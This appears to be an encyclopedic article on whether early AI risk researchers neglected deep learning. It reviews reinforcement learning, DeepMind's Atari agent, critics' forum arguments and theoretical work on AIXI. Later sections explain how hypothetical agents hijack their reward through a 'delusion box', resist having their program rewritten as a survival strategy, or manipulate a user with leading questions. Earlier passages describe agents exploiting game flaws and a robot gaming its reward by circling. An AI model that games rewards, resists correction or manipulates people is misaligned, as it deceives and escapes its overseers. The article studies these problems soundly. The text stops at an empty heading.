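# Machine learning theory versus deep learning practice in early AI risk research

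## Learning theory, deep networks and the people concerned

Early AI risk research is the work a small group of people did before 2017 on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity. They worked mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University and on the internet forum LessWrong, and had some allies in university departments. Much of what they wrote was philosophy, or mathematics about how a very capable machine would behave. In the same years, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, became the leading method in AI, and critics have since accused the AI risk researchers of neglecting it.

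### Basic concepts of machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve through data or experience, without a programmer writing out each rule. In supervised learning, the data come with the right answers attached. For example, a program might adjust itself until its labels for thousands of photographs match the "cat" or "dog" labels supplied with them. The test is whether it also labels new photographs correctly.

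Reinforcement learning has no answer key. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, and it has to find out by trial which actions bring reward. An agent learning the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, gets points for broken bricks and no instruction about where to put the paddle. The state is the situation at a given moment: where the paddle, the ball and the remaining bricks are, and which way the ball is moving. An action is one of the moves open to the agent, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. (Inverse reinforcement learning runs the problem backwards, from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it.)

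Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent needs some way to weigh later points against earlier ones. The usual way is discounting. Each future reward shrinks by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, and the agent tries to maximise the sum, which is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a point now. Suppose an agent can take one point immediately and end the game, or wait one step and take two. Waiting is worth 1.8 points at γ = 0.9, so the agent should wait. At γ = 0.4 waiting is worth 0.8, so the best policy is to take the single point, even though the rewards have not changed.

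Bayesian updating is a rule for changing one's confidence in a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. The learner multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a coin seems equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. After one throw lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After three heads in a row it is 8/9, and a single tail reduces it to zero.

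The calculation is easy with two hypotheses, but nobody can do it exactly with all the hypotheses that might bear on a camera image. A theorist can still define a learner that does it exactly, and study that learner on paper. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an uncomputable agent that weighs every computable environment in this way. An idealised learner is a mathematical agent like this, defined without regard to whether anyone could build or run it.

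### Deep networks and work with them

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function, which may simply turn negative totals into zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a network with many layers is called deep. *Deep learning* (2015), a review article in the journal *Nature*, describes such networks as learning representations of their data at several levels of abstraction. In an image network, very roughly, early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. The network learns these features during training, without programmers specifying them.

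Training begins with random weights. The network processes some examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the targets. The backpropagation algorithm then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For example, a network with a single weight, w, might multiply its input by w. If the input is 2, the target is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the slope of the error with respect to w is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8 and lowers the error to 5.76. A deep network is trained the same way, but with millions of weights updated at once, usually on small random batches of examples.

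Hands-on work, meaning training a deep network or experimenting on a trained one, involves a lot more than that loop. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a well-documented example from the period. The network, built at the London company DeepMind, learned to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score.

Processing full frames of 210 by 160 colour pixels took a lot of computation, so they reduced each frame to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels and gave the network the last four frames together. They made the frames square only because their image-processing code expected it. The network had two layers of small filters that slide across the image, then a layer of 256 units, then one output for each joystick action. Because scores vary so much between games, they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative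 one to −1 during training, accepting that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. They trained the agent for ten million frames. It began with purely random moves, and the share of random moves fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

Training can fail in reinforcement learning because an agent's current policy determines the data it learns from next. If moving left looks best, the training data fill up with positions on the left; when moving right starts to look better, the data shift to the right, and the weights may oscillate or diverge. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stores its most recent million frames of play and trains on random samples from them, so that old and new experience mix. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), performance deteriorated severely when DeepMind removed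 experience replay from a later version of the agent.

The last step is to examine what the network has learned, since a high score can have more than one explanation. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier system, HyperNEAT, which evolves networks instead of training them by gradient descent. After repeated runs against the same predictable game sequences, it found strategies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games. Somebody has to look at the play itself to distinguish this from skilled play, because the scores alone would not show the difference.

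### A proof and an experiment

Breakout also serves to show how differently a theorist and an experimenter can learn about one problem. Write Q(s, a) for the highest expected return open to an agent that takes action a in state s and plays perfectly from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is an average over chance. A move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best move after it. One can find the values by starting with any guesses, putting them into the right-hand side, and repeating with the results as the new guesses. Each round cuts the largest remaining error to at most γ times what it was, so with γ at 0.9, fifty rounds leave at most about half a per cent of the original error. The guesses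 converge on the true values, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest value is then optimal. The theorem covers every finite problem of this form, including Breakout, and its proof requires no experiments.

However, Mnih and colleagues call the procedure "totally impractical", and it would be for playing Breakout, because it estimates each possible sequence of screens and moves separately, without using what it learned from other sequences. A network can estimate values for unfamiliar screens from their similarity to familiar ones, but the guarantee no longer holds when a network is used. Researchers had already shown that Q-learning, a method that estimates the same values by trial and error, could diverge when combined with nonlinear functions such as neural networks. In response, most of the field had turned to linear functions, which had better guarantees. Some newer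 methods had convergence proofs, but in 2013 none of those proofs covered a nonlinear network learning to control something.

So the DeepMind group had to run the network to see what it would do. It trained stably enough to play well, and Kumaran and Hassabis singled out the later version's play in Breakout, where it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball went behind and knocked out bricks from the back. One could perhaps have worked out from the rules that an optimal player would tunnel, but the theorem does not settle whether this particular network, with this training, would learn to do so.

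The experiment has the opposite weakness, since it shows what one training recipe produced on a certain set of games but does not guarantee the result on another game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that strong play was difficult in a few of the Atari games, and that a 2020 system used an additional controller to succeed across 57 of them.

### The rise of deep learning

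Neural networks were not new in 2012. Some twenty years before the Atari paper, TD-Gammon, a program with a single hidden layer of units between input and output, had reached superhuman strength at backgammon by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat the feat in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers came to regard backgammon as a special case. Opinion changed over about four years:

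- 2012: Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented the network that became known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes, and made considerably fewer errors than any earlier system.
- December 2013: the first Atari agent played seven games with one architecture and one set of training settings. It beat all previous methods on six of them and a human expert on three.
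- February 2015: a second version, which DeepMind published in *Nature*, played 49 games. It beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional human tester's level on over half.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one.

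### MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong

All three places where AI risk researchers gathered are older than AlexNet. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence"; reducing the danger from an unfriendly one became the mission later. MIRI took its current name in January 2013, after Singularity University, a separate body, had acquired the institute's annual conference. MIRI (2013) wrote that the new name reflected "our shifting priorities toward more technical research", by which it meant mathematical research. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the turn from public outreach to mathematical research to 2013–2015, and the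 EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, quotes a mission of developing "formal tools" for the design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to bring philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together on large questions about humanity's future. AI was not its main subject at first. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by a long-serving member who warns that it will not be unbiased. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became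 *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg recalls that people who built AI systems doubted there was any real science in the subject, and partly for that reason FHI's members began to attend and publish at AI conferences. The institute closed in April 2024.

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting one's own errors of judgement. Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing there in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009 and seeded it with the Sequences, a long run of daily essays. The site's declared subject was human rationality, and Bayesian updating was part of its common vocabulary. A commenter on the history posted on LessWrong calls Yudkowsky "a staunch Bayesian". The site also became an important place to discuss AI risk. Activity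 fell in 2015 and 2016, until a team under Oliver Habryka took over and relaunched the site in 2017. The LessWrong and FHI circles overlapped a good deal. Overcoming Bias had started as an FHI project, and Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

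## Two versions of the charge, and how to test them

Most people who accuse early AI risk researchers of neglecting deep learning have done so in forum comments and reviews, several years after the period in question. They mean different things. Some are talking about what MIRI's staff worked on, and some about what Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted. Others think his arguments should have changed once deep networks succeeded.

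### The charge in its makers' words

Jacob Cannell wrote blog posts about AI safety and neuroscience between 2010 and 2015, and later returned to LessWrong as a prolific commenter while running a startup, according to *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. In a discussion there, he argued that MIRI "bet heavily against" deep learning "and lost on that bet just as heavily". Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that this was "straightforwardly true in two different ways". The exchange appears to date from about 2021, since Bensinger refers to "2021-style ML methods".

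Bensinger wrote that before the deep learning revolution, Yudkowsky did not predict that neural networks would be a big deal. He expected milestones such as mastering Go to come from some approach other than neural networks or the older symbolic AI, in which programmers write out symbols and the rules for manipulating them. Bensinger also wrote that MIRI thought nobody could align deep learning systems, meaning make them reliably pursue the goals their designers intended, so it looked for kinds of AI that would be easier to align. MIRI expected this project to fail but thought it was worth attempting.

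Bensinger did not accept that MIRI had lost on the most important question, which was whether deep networks would turn out easier to align than MIRI had expected. He and his colleagues were as pessimistic about that as ever. Cannell partly agreed that current methods offered no robust solution, but he had more hope for an approximate one copied from the brain circuits that underlie human empathy. Neither discussed whether anyone at MIRI had trained a network.

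In another LessWrong thread, a critic cited hiring as evidence of a bet against neural networks, saying that Yudkowsky had recruited people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy and ignored neuroscience and early deep learning. A defender answered that their job was to state precisely what one would want from an AI and what might prevent one from getting it, however the AI worked, rather than to work out how to build one. The critic largely agreed, but still thought MIRI had missed an opportunity to study neural networks. He also called its approach a reasonable bet for at least one team to make, in case the enthusiasts for neural networks were wrong. The charge that MIRI neglected deep networks is therefore separate from the charge that it chose badly.

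Clara Collier made a different complaint in her 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, for *Asterisk* magazine. A commenter quoted the review at length under the EA Forum post *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. Collier recalled that the AI models in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts were hand-coded, and that for years he was "highly skeptical of neural networks", though mainstream researchers at the time didn't see much potential in deep learning either. She gave him credit for admitting the mistake, but objected that the book discusses deep networks throughout and still comes to the conclusions he had already reached about a completely different technology.

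The commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, added that Yudkowsky has no "research/engineering experience with deep learning" and relies on loose analogies when he writes about its dangers. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who did not claim to speak for Yudkowsky, replied that the question of symbolic AI versus deep learning "was never a crux". He said some of Yudkowsky's guesses about which methods would work were wrong, but the argument for AI risk depended only on how capable a system is and how precisely anyone can pin down its goals. Sabien compared this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where one cannot predict the moves but can be confident that Stockfish will win. Another participant objected that MIRI's claim that powerful AI would very probably kill everyone is much narrower than the claim that AI is hard to make safe, and that a poor record of prediction does matter here because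 defending the narrower claim requires details about how real systems work.

If Sabien is right, the failed guesses don't weaken the argument for AI risk, and he could be right even if nobody at MIRI had ever worked with a neural network. One LessWrong commenter, speaking as an outsider, does address MIRI's practical experience, finding it "not obvious" that people there had systematically acquired hands-on technical understanding of AI systems, even at a small scale.

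A related complaint is that the field is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who bypass peer review, publish on their own forums and often share friends, funders and offices. Insularity might help explain a neglect of deep networks, but it is not evidence of one, since an insular community could still train networks every day.

### McLean's interviews

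The criticism also comes from inside the field. Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes or was making any now, and published a summary of the interviews in 2024. Nine were concerned about overreliance on the theoretical arguments in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Four complained that research itself had been too theoretical, mostly with past research in mind. Two pointed to MIRI's reliance on idealised models of agency such as AIXI.

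Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought past theory-only projects "did not work that well" and expected the same of current ones. Jamie Bernardi argued that people had originally imagined a reinforcement learner reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems get their power from huge amounts of training data. Alex Turner objected to a specific claim about reward in *Superintelligence*. Adam Gleave wanted more empirical work but warned against going too far. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's choice of theory as the best option available at the time.

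McLean described his post as his own qualitative interpretation of a loose collection of semi-structured interviews, not a systematic survey of a representative sample. Not every subject came up in every interview, so the figure of nine means that at least nine people held the view and thought it important enough to mention. The other eight did not necessarily disagree. The same person can also appear under several themes, so the counts of nine, four and two may not represent fifteen different critics. Asking about mistakes tends to produce complaints, and McLean acknowledged the "negative skew" of his questioning.

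Subject to those limits, the interviews show that many people in the field share some of the critics' unease, but they are weak evidence about what anyone did before 2017. A complaint that the Sequences are too abstract is not evidence of how many networks their readers trained. The four who criticised research offer more relevant evidence, but "too theoretical" could describe either a proof about an uncomputable agent or an algorithm tested on a small simulated robot.

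### Inverse reinforcement learning as a counterexample

The usual defence against the claim that people worried about AI risk ignored machine learning is a list of papers. The list tends to include work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL); value learning, the wider project of having machines learn what people want; and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a 2016 framework in which a robot assists a person whose reward it does not know. All of this is machine learning by any ordinary definition, so anyone who makes the claim has to explain why this work doesn't count.

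All three came up in the discussion between Cannell and Bensinger, but for a different purpose. Bensinger complained about a comment that amounted to asking him, "So you’ve never heard of CIRL?" He could not tell what the question was meant to establish, since he might be unimpressed for reasons other than ignorance. He might think that CIRL was not a large advance or that it resembled MIRI's own work, or he might like it and expect many more insights of the same size. The dispute was apparently about how much progress alignment research had made, so CIRL served as a reproach to Bensinger, a MIRI employee. The same paper would count in AI risk researchers' favour if the dispute were about whether they knew any machine learning.

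One researcher called CIRL "pretty promising" for certain approaches to building advanced AI, but explicitly excluded scaled-up deep learning. A paper can be a real contribution to machine learning, by people who took AI risk seriously, and still have little to do with practical experience of deep networks.

### Three claims and what would refute them

The weaker charge is that AI risk researchers ignored machine learning. The stronger charge is that they did not train or study deep networks, and so did not learn from practice with them. Critics often mix in the claim that these researchers failed to foresee deep learning's success.

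| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Evidence that would leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker charge: they ignored machine learning | One substantial paper of theirs about systems that learn | A passing mention of machine learning in an essay |
| Stronger charge: they did not train or study deep networks, and so did not learn from practice | A body of hands-on work on safety questions, from more than one or two people | Any number of papers about learners that contain no deep network |
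| Forecasting claim: they did not foresee deep learning's success | Dated predictions, made before the success, that deep networks would go far | Proof that most other experts were wrong as well |

The weaker charge is that early researchers did none of the work in question, so a single example refutes it. The other charge is that they did very little of it, and testing that requires counting how much they did. Defenders of the early researchers often answer this second charge with a single example, which does little to refute it.

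Read literally, the stronger charge, "they trained none", would also be refuted by a single trained network, but a critic could reasonably reply that one is still very few. It is fairer to read the charge as a claim about quantity from the start and to compare the amount of hands-on work with everything else the same people produced. If a group published a hundred technical papers and three of them involved a trained deep network, "none" would be false, but the criticism would still be mostly right. If forty of them did, the criticism would be wrong. The boundary between these cases is inexact, but the evidence may not fall anywhere near it.

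The second half of the stronger charge, that the researchers did not learn from practice, needs separate evidence because people can learn from experiments they did not run. Gwern Branwen, an essayist and LessWrong regular, says he became convinced that deep learning was different from earlier waves of neural network research by closely following the technical literature, where he collected examples of networks improving as they grew. A researcher who did the same before 2017 and changed an argument about AI risk as a result would have learned from practice secondhand, which would weaken the second half of the charge but not the first. Reading is probably a worse way to learn some things, such as how often training fails for reasons that never appear in a published paper.

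The forecasting claim is separate from both charges, because someone can predict that deep networks will transform AI without ever training one, or train them for years and still expect progress to stop. A researcher's low opinion of neural networks would help explain a lack of work with them, but it cannot show that he did not work with them.

There is reasonable evidence for the forecasting claim in Yudkowsky's case, since Bensinger conceded the point about Go and Yudkowsky has acknowledged being wrong. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more layers of transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to lead all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person. He said GPT-4 had already gone beyond where he thought this method would reach. There is less evidence for the years before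 2017. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked whether he had made predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, Yudkowsky answered that none especially came to mind. He added that, on his view of the future, he was not supposed to know such things except in rare cases.

### A rule for sorting the work

To test the stronger charge one has to sort the work by what its authors did. A title is not a good guide, because the words "learning" and "agent" appear in papers of every kind. There are three classes:

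- Class 1: the authors analyse a learner that nobody could run, such as AIXI.
- Class 2: they prove results about, or run, a learner that contains no deep network.
- Class 3: they train a deep network or run experiments on a trained one. This is hands-on work.

A paper goes in the highest class that any substantial part of it reaches. Essays that discuss machine learning without analysing or running a particular learner are not classified, but they may still count as evidence against the weaker charge if they treat machine learning seriously.

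It also matters whether each piece of work addressed a safety question, such as whether an agent would resist being switched off or could earn a high score in a way its designers did not want. The first Atari agent belongs in class 3, but Mnih and colleagues built it to find out whether a network could learn to play from the screen. Work like theirs could have taught a worried researcher a lot about networks. It would count as evidence of practical experience, but not as safety research.

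Two invented cases show how the rule works when the answer is not obvious. In the first, a mathematician proves that an idealised Bayesian agent would disable its off switch under certain conditions. To illustrate the theorem, she writes a small program in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, one of which contains a switch. The program stores its value estimates in a table, with one number for each square and action, and the agent learns to block the switch. The theorem alone would be class 1. The program moves the paper into class 2, because it runs a learner that could have behaved differently from what she expected. The paper is not class 3, however lifelike the agent's behaviour looks, because the program has no deep network. The paper does ask a safety question.

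In the second case, two roboticists want a machine to infer what a person wants by watching her tidy a kitchen. They infer the reward with a short statistical calculation. It cannot take camera images directly, so they download a deep network that somebody else trained to recognise objects and use its output ("cup", "plate", "sink") as the input. The paper does use deep learning, but it belongs in class 2 because the roboticists neither trained the network nor experimented on it.

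A small change would move the project into class 3. Suppose the researchers noticed that the network often mistook dirty plates for clean ones, measured how this distorted the inferred reward, and retrained the network to see whether the distortion went away. They would then have studied how a trained network's mistakes lead a machine to misjudge what someone wants, which is a safety question, and they would have learned about it from the network's behavior. In the original version, they downloaded the network and learned nothing of this kind from it.

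The rule ranks work only by its contact with deep networks. A class 1 theorem may be more important than a class 3 experiment, and researchers often learn very little from their own experiments with networks.

### Fixing the dates

Work published in 2016, the last year of the period, needs to be counted separately from everything earlier. Several of the papers that defenders most like to cite, including the one on CIRL, appeared that year. By then AlexNet was four years old, the Atari results were well known and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. These papers are a good answer to a critic who says that AI risk researchers did nothing before 2017, but not to one who says that they were slow to take up deep learning.

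Each item should be dated by its first public version, whether a preprint, technical report or conference paper. Some 2016 papers must have begun in 2015 or earlier, so this rule is slightly unfair to their authors. But outsiders can rarely establish when a project started, and if defenders could date a paper from its first idea, critics could just as fairly date it from when people first noticed it.

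The years from 2012, when AlexNet appeared, matter most. In 2008, when Yudkowsky was writing many of the posts that critics now quote, most people working on AI did not train deep networks. By 2015 deep learning results were in the newspapers, and a researcher who still had no contact with the method had passed it up. A total for the whole period would hide this difference.

### How the judgement goes wrong

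People arguing about this can easily mix up different periods. One person quotes a post from 2008, another replies with a paper from 2016, and each believes the other has been refuted. Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-4 can cause the same confusion. Google introduced the transformer in 2017 (*Transformer*), so nobody could have had an opinion about stacking transformer layers in the period at issue. The remark shows that Yudkowsky underestimated one kind of deep learning later on, and at most suggests what he might have thought earlier.

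Another mistake is to count people when the question is about work. Suppose five of ten researchers worried about AI risk had trained deep networks. They might have done so only as students, on problems unrelated to safety, and then written only theory, in which case the count would overstate the field's practical experience. A count could also understate it, if one person had produced a dozen relevant experiments and the other nine had produced none. McLean's figures are also counts of people, and they measure opinions. The choice of whom to include can by itself decide the result. Cannell's accusation was about MIRI, so experiments at a university do not answer it, though they do answer an accusation against AI risk researchers in general.

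Memory is the least reliable kind of evidence, as Bouchard's comments show. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, Bouchard wrote that in 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky was still claiming that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Bouchard was recalling an exchange in a Facebook group, and in a different comment dated it to around 2017.

Another forum user said the claim about symbolic AI seemed to be made up, and quoted Yudkowsky as writing in 2008 that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". Bouchard insisted that the exchange had happened and that Yudkowsky had denied that deep learning was the royal road to AGI. Someone else asked whether Bouchard could find the post.

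On 18 January 2026 Bouchard added a correction in the comments. After finding the old Facebook threads, Bouchard said the recollections were wrong in "some important details" and asked readers to treat them as unreliable. The exchanges took place between about 2016 and 2018, with both Yudkowsky and Bensinger.

Part of the trouble may have been a false choice between deep learning and symbolic AI. As another participant pointed out, "not deep learning" covers a huge range of methods, including evolutionary algorithms, probabilistic programming and support vector machines, a statistical technique for classifying data. A person could doubt deep learning in 2016 without believing in symbolic AI. Ten years later, it would be natural to remember the doubt and assume that the person had believed in symbolic AI instead.

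The correction removes one piece of evidence but does not show that Yudkowsky expected deep learning to succeed. Bensinger's statement that Yudkowsky expected some other approach to master Go does not depend on Bouchard's memory. But it is also a recollection, made about five years after AlphaGo's victory. A dated prediction from before 2016 would be much better evidence.

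## Idealised Bayesian and reinforcement learners

Many of the papers that defenders cite are about mathematical agents derived from AIXI. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) introduced AIXI as a candidate for the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Over the next sixteen years, other researchers used similar mathematics to work out what a very capable learner would do if it could tamper with its reward, rewrite its own program or disable its off switch.

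In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) proposed AIXI, an agent that nobody can run, as a definition of the AI problem. He argued that a lack of computing power was only part of the difficulty. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody had said exactly what problem the machine has to solve.

### How AIXI works

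In each cycle of interaction, AIXI outputs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The record of these exchanges is called the history. Hutter assumes only that the environment behaves like some computer program, and the agent does not know which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* compares this kind of learner to an ideal scientist who experiments on a black box and guesses what program is inside.

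At the start, every possible program is a hypothesis, and a program q that is |q| bits long has the weight 2^(−|q|). A ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start out more probable than complicated ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this preference to Ockham's razor, and the policy of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence to Epicurus. The agent learns by elimination. A program drops out as soon as its output differs from what the agent observed, just as the hypothesis of a two-headed coin drops out after a single tail. The weight of a history h is the total weight of the surviving programs:

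ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), over all programs q that reproduce h

To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible continuation of the history up to the end of a fixed lifetime:

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · ( r + V(h, a, o, r) )

The sum is over the observations o and rewards r that could follow action a. The term ξ(o, r | h, a) is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs predicting o and r, and V is zero once the lifetime is over. The formula resembles the Bellman equation but uses the whole history instead of the current state.

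Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and AIXI has one action left. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the other, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the 10-bit program is true, pressing the left button earns 1 point and pressing the right earns nothing. If the 12-bit program is true, pressing left earns nothing and pressing right earns 6. Pressing left earns 0.8 points on average and pressing right earns 1.2, so AIXI presses right, even though it will probably get nothing. If there were more actions to come, the formula would also count the benefit of finding out which program is true. AIXI therefore has no separate rule for exploring, whereas the Atari agent explores by making random moves.

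Nobody can carry out this calculation. There are infinitely many programs, and some run for ever without producing any output. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the programs that do this, so no machine can work out exactly which programs are consistent with the agent's observations. Hutter also described a version called AIXItl, limited to programs of at most l bits and t steps of computation per cycle. Its computing time is of the order of t · 2^l. If l is 100, about enough bits to store a twelve-letter word, 2^l is about 10^30. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) later examined how far from computable the full agent is.

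This is a theory of learning, and Hutter saw it as a break with symbolic AI. He wrote in February 2012 that AI research had gone wrong early on by concentrating on logical deduction and neglecting inference from evidence. He also complained that most people in machine learning, except those in reinforcement learning, were not interested in general intelligence. The same article, written before AlexNet came out later that year, lists neural networks among the field's past waves, between expert systems and "soft approaches".

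### The delusion box

AIXI receives its reward as part of its observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what would happen if such an agent could control what it observed. They thought any intelligent agent in the real world probably could, since it could change its surroundings, including the hardware that delivers the reward. They also described a simpler shortcut, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon discovers that it can drive in circles.

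Their model puts a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a short program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any time, for example to report the maximum reward whatever happens.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that learn and plan in the same way as AIXI but have different utility functions, meaning different rules for scoring a history:

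- The reinforcement learner scores a history by its reward, so it sets the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.
- The goal-seeker scores a point when its observations show that it has reached a goal. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- The prediction-seeker scores a point for every observation it predicts correctly. It makes the box output a sequence that is very easy to predict.
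- The knowledge-seeker scores more highly the more programs it can rule out. It does not keep using the box, because observations that it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

Let p be the reinforcement learner's probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let m be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most p·m + (1 − p), even if every world without a box gives the maximum reward. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − m). If m is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and an agent that has explored its surroundings could be almost certain that the box is there.

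In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau's companion paper had let the environment read the program but not change it. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if something alters its program. Ring and Orseau argued that its best strategy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They showed this for a simplified case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to zero. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker also have a reason to survive, but they have to overwrite their observations to use the box, which prevents them from seeing danger.

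Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and backed most of them with "arguments" instead of proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) noted that the arguments about the box were incomplete but that they do not depend on AIXI's prior. They would apply to any agent that believes the box exists, can plan to use it and chooses actions to maximise the reward signal. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

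Ring and Orseau chose the knowledge-seeker for a general AI because it behaves as its designers intended. It could still be dangerous to people, since nothing in its utility function concerns them. Hibbard objected that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many different purposes.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an essay on the goals of advanced AI, cites the delusion box in a footnote that sets aside "today's reinforcement learning agents". Such an agent might seize control of its own reward, and might never become superintelligent because it does not model itself. The essay is about a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. In this case, the theory gave people worried about AI risk a reason to pay less attention to existing learners.

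### Uncertainty about what to value

Daniel Dewey, who joined FHI at about this time, made one proposal for such a design in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that a reinforcement learner would alter its environment to get reward whether or not this achieved its designers' goals. His alternative, the value learner, has no reward. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which it revises as evidence comes in. In simplified notation, an action a is worth

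Σ P(h | past, a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

The first sum is over complete future histories h, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes action a. The second is over utility functions U, each weighted by its probability given h. AIXI's formula has the total reward in h in place of the second sum. Dewey's agent therefore gains nothing by faking a reward signal, unless its designers have told it to treat that signal as evidence about what they want.

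*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's agent, uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at work or at home. Suppose the drone gives each place a probability of one half. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 if the person is at home and 0.6 if they are at work, because the sandwich gets cold on the way. Delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. Flying straight to the house then has an expected value of 0.5. If the drone asks first and the customer answers honestly, the expected value is 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6. The agent's formula therefore makes the drone ask, without any special instruction to do so.

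However, the probabilities P(U | h) depend on the history, which the agent helps to determine. Suppose the drone can ask a leading question that always gets the answer "home", and its designers have made it believe any answer. Asking the leading question is then worth 1, more than the 0.8 from an honest question, so the drone manipulates its customer. If its rule for evidence treated the answer to a leading question as uninformative, the drone would still assign probability one half to each place after asking it, and would do better to ask honestly.

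Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) addressed this problem. It compared value learning to the way children acquire values, and set out the conditions under which some types of agent will steer the process towards values that are easy to satisfy. It also gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. Neither this result nor Dewey's formula specifies how evidence such as a spoken answer or an angry gesture should change the probabilities. Someone still has to write that rule, which may well be most of the work of designing a value learner.

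### Utility computed from a model of the world

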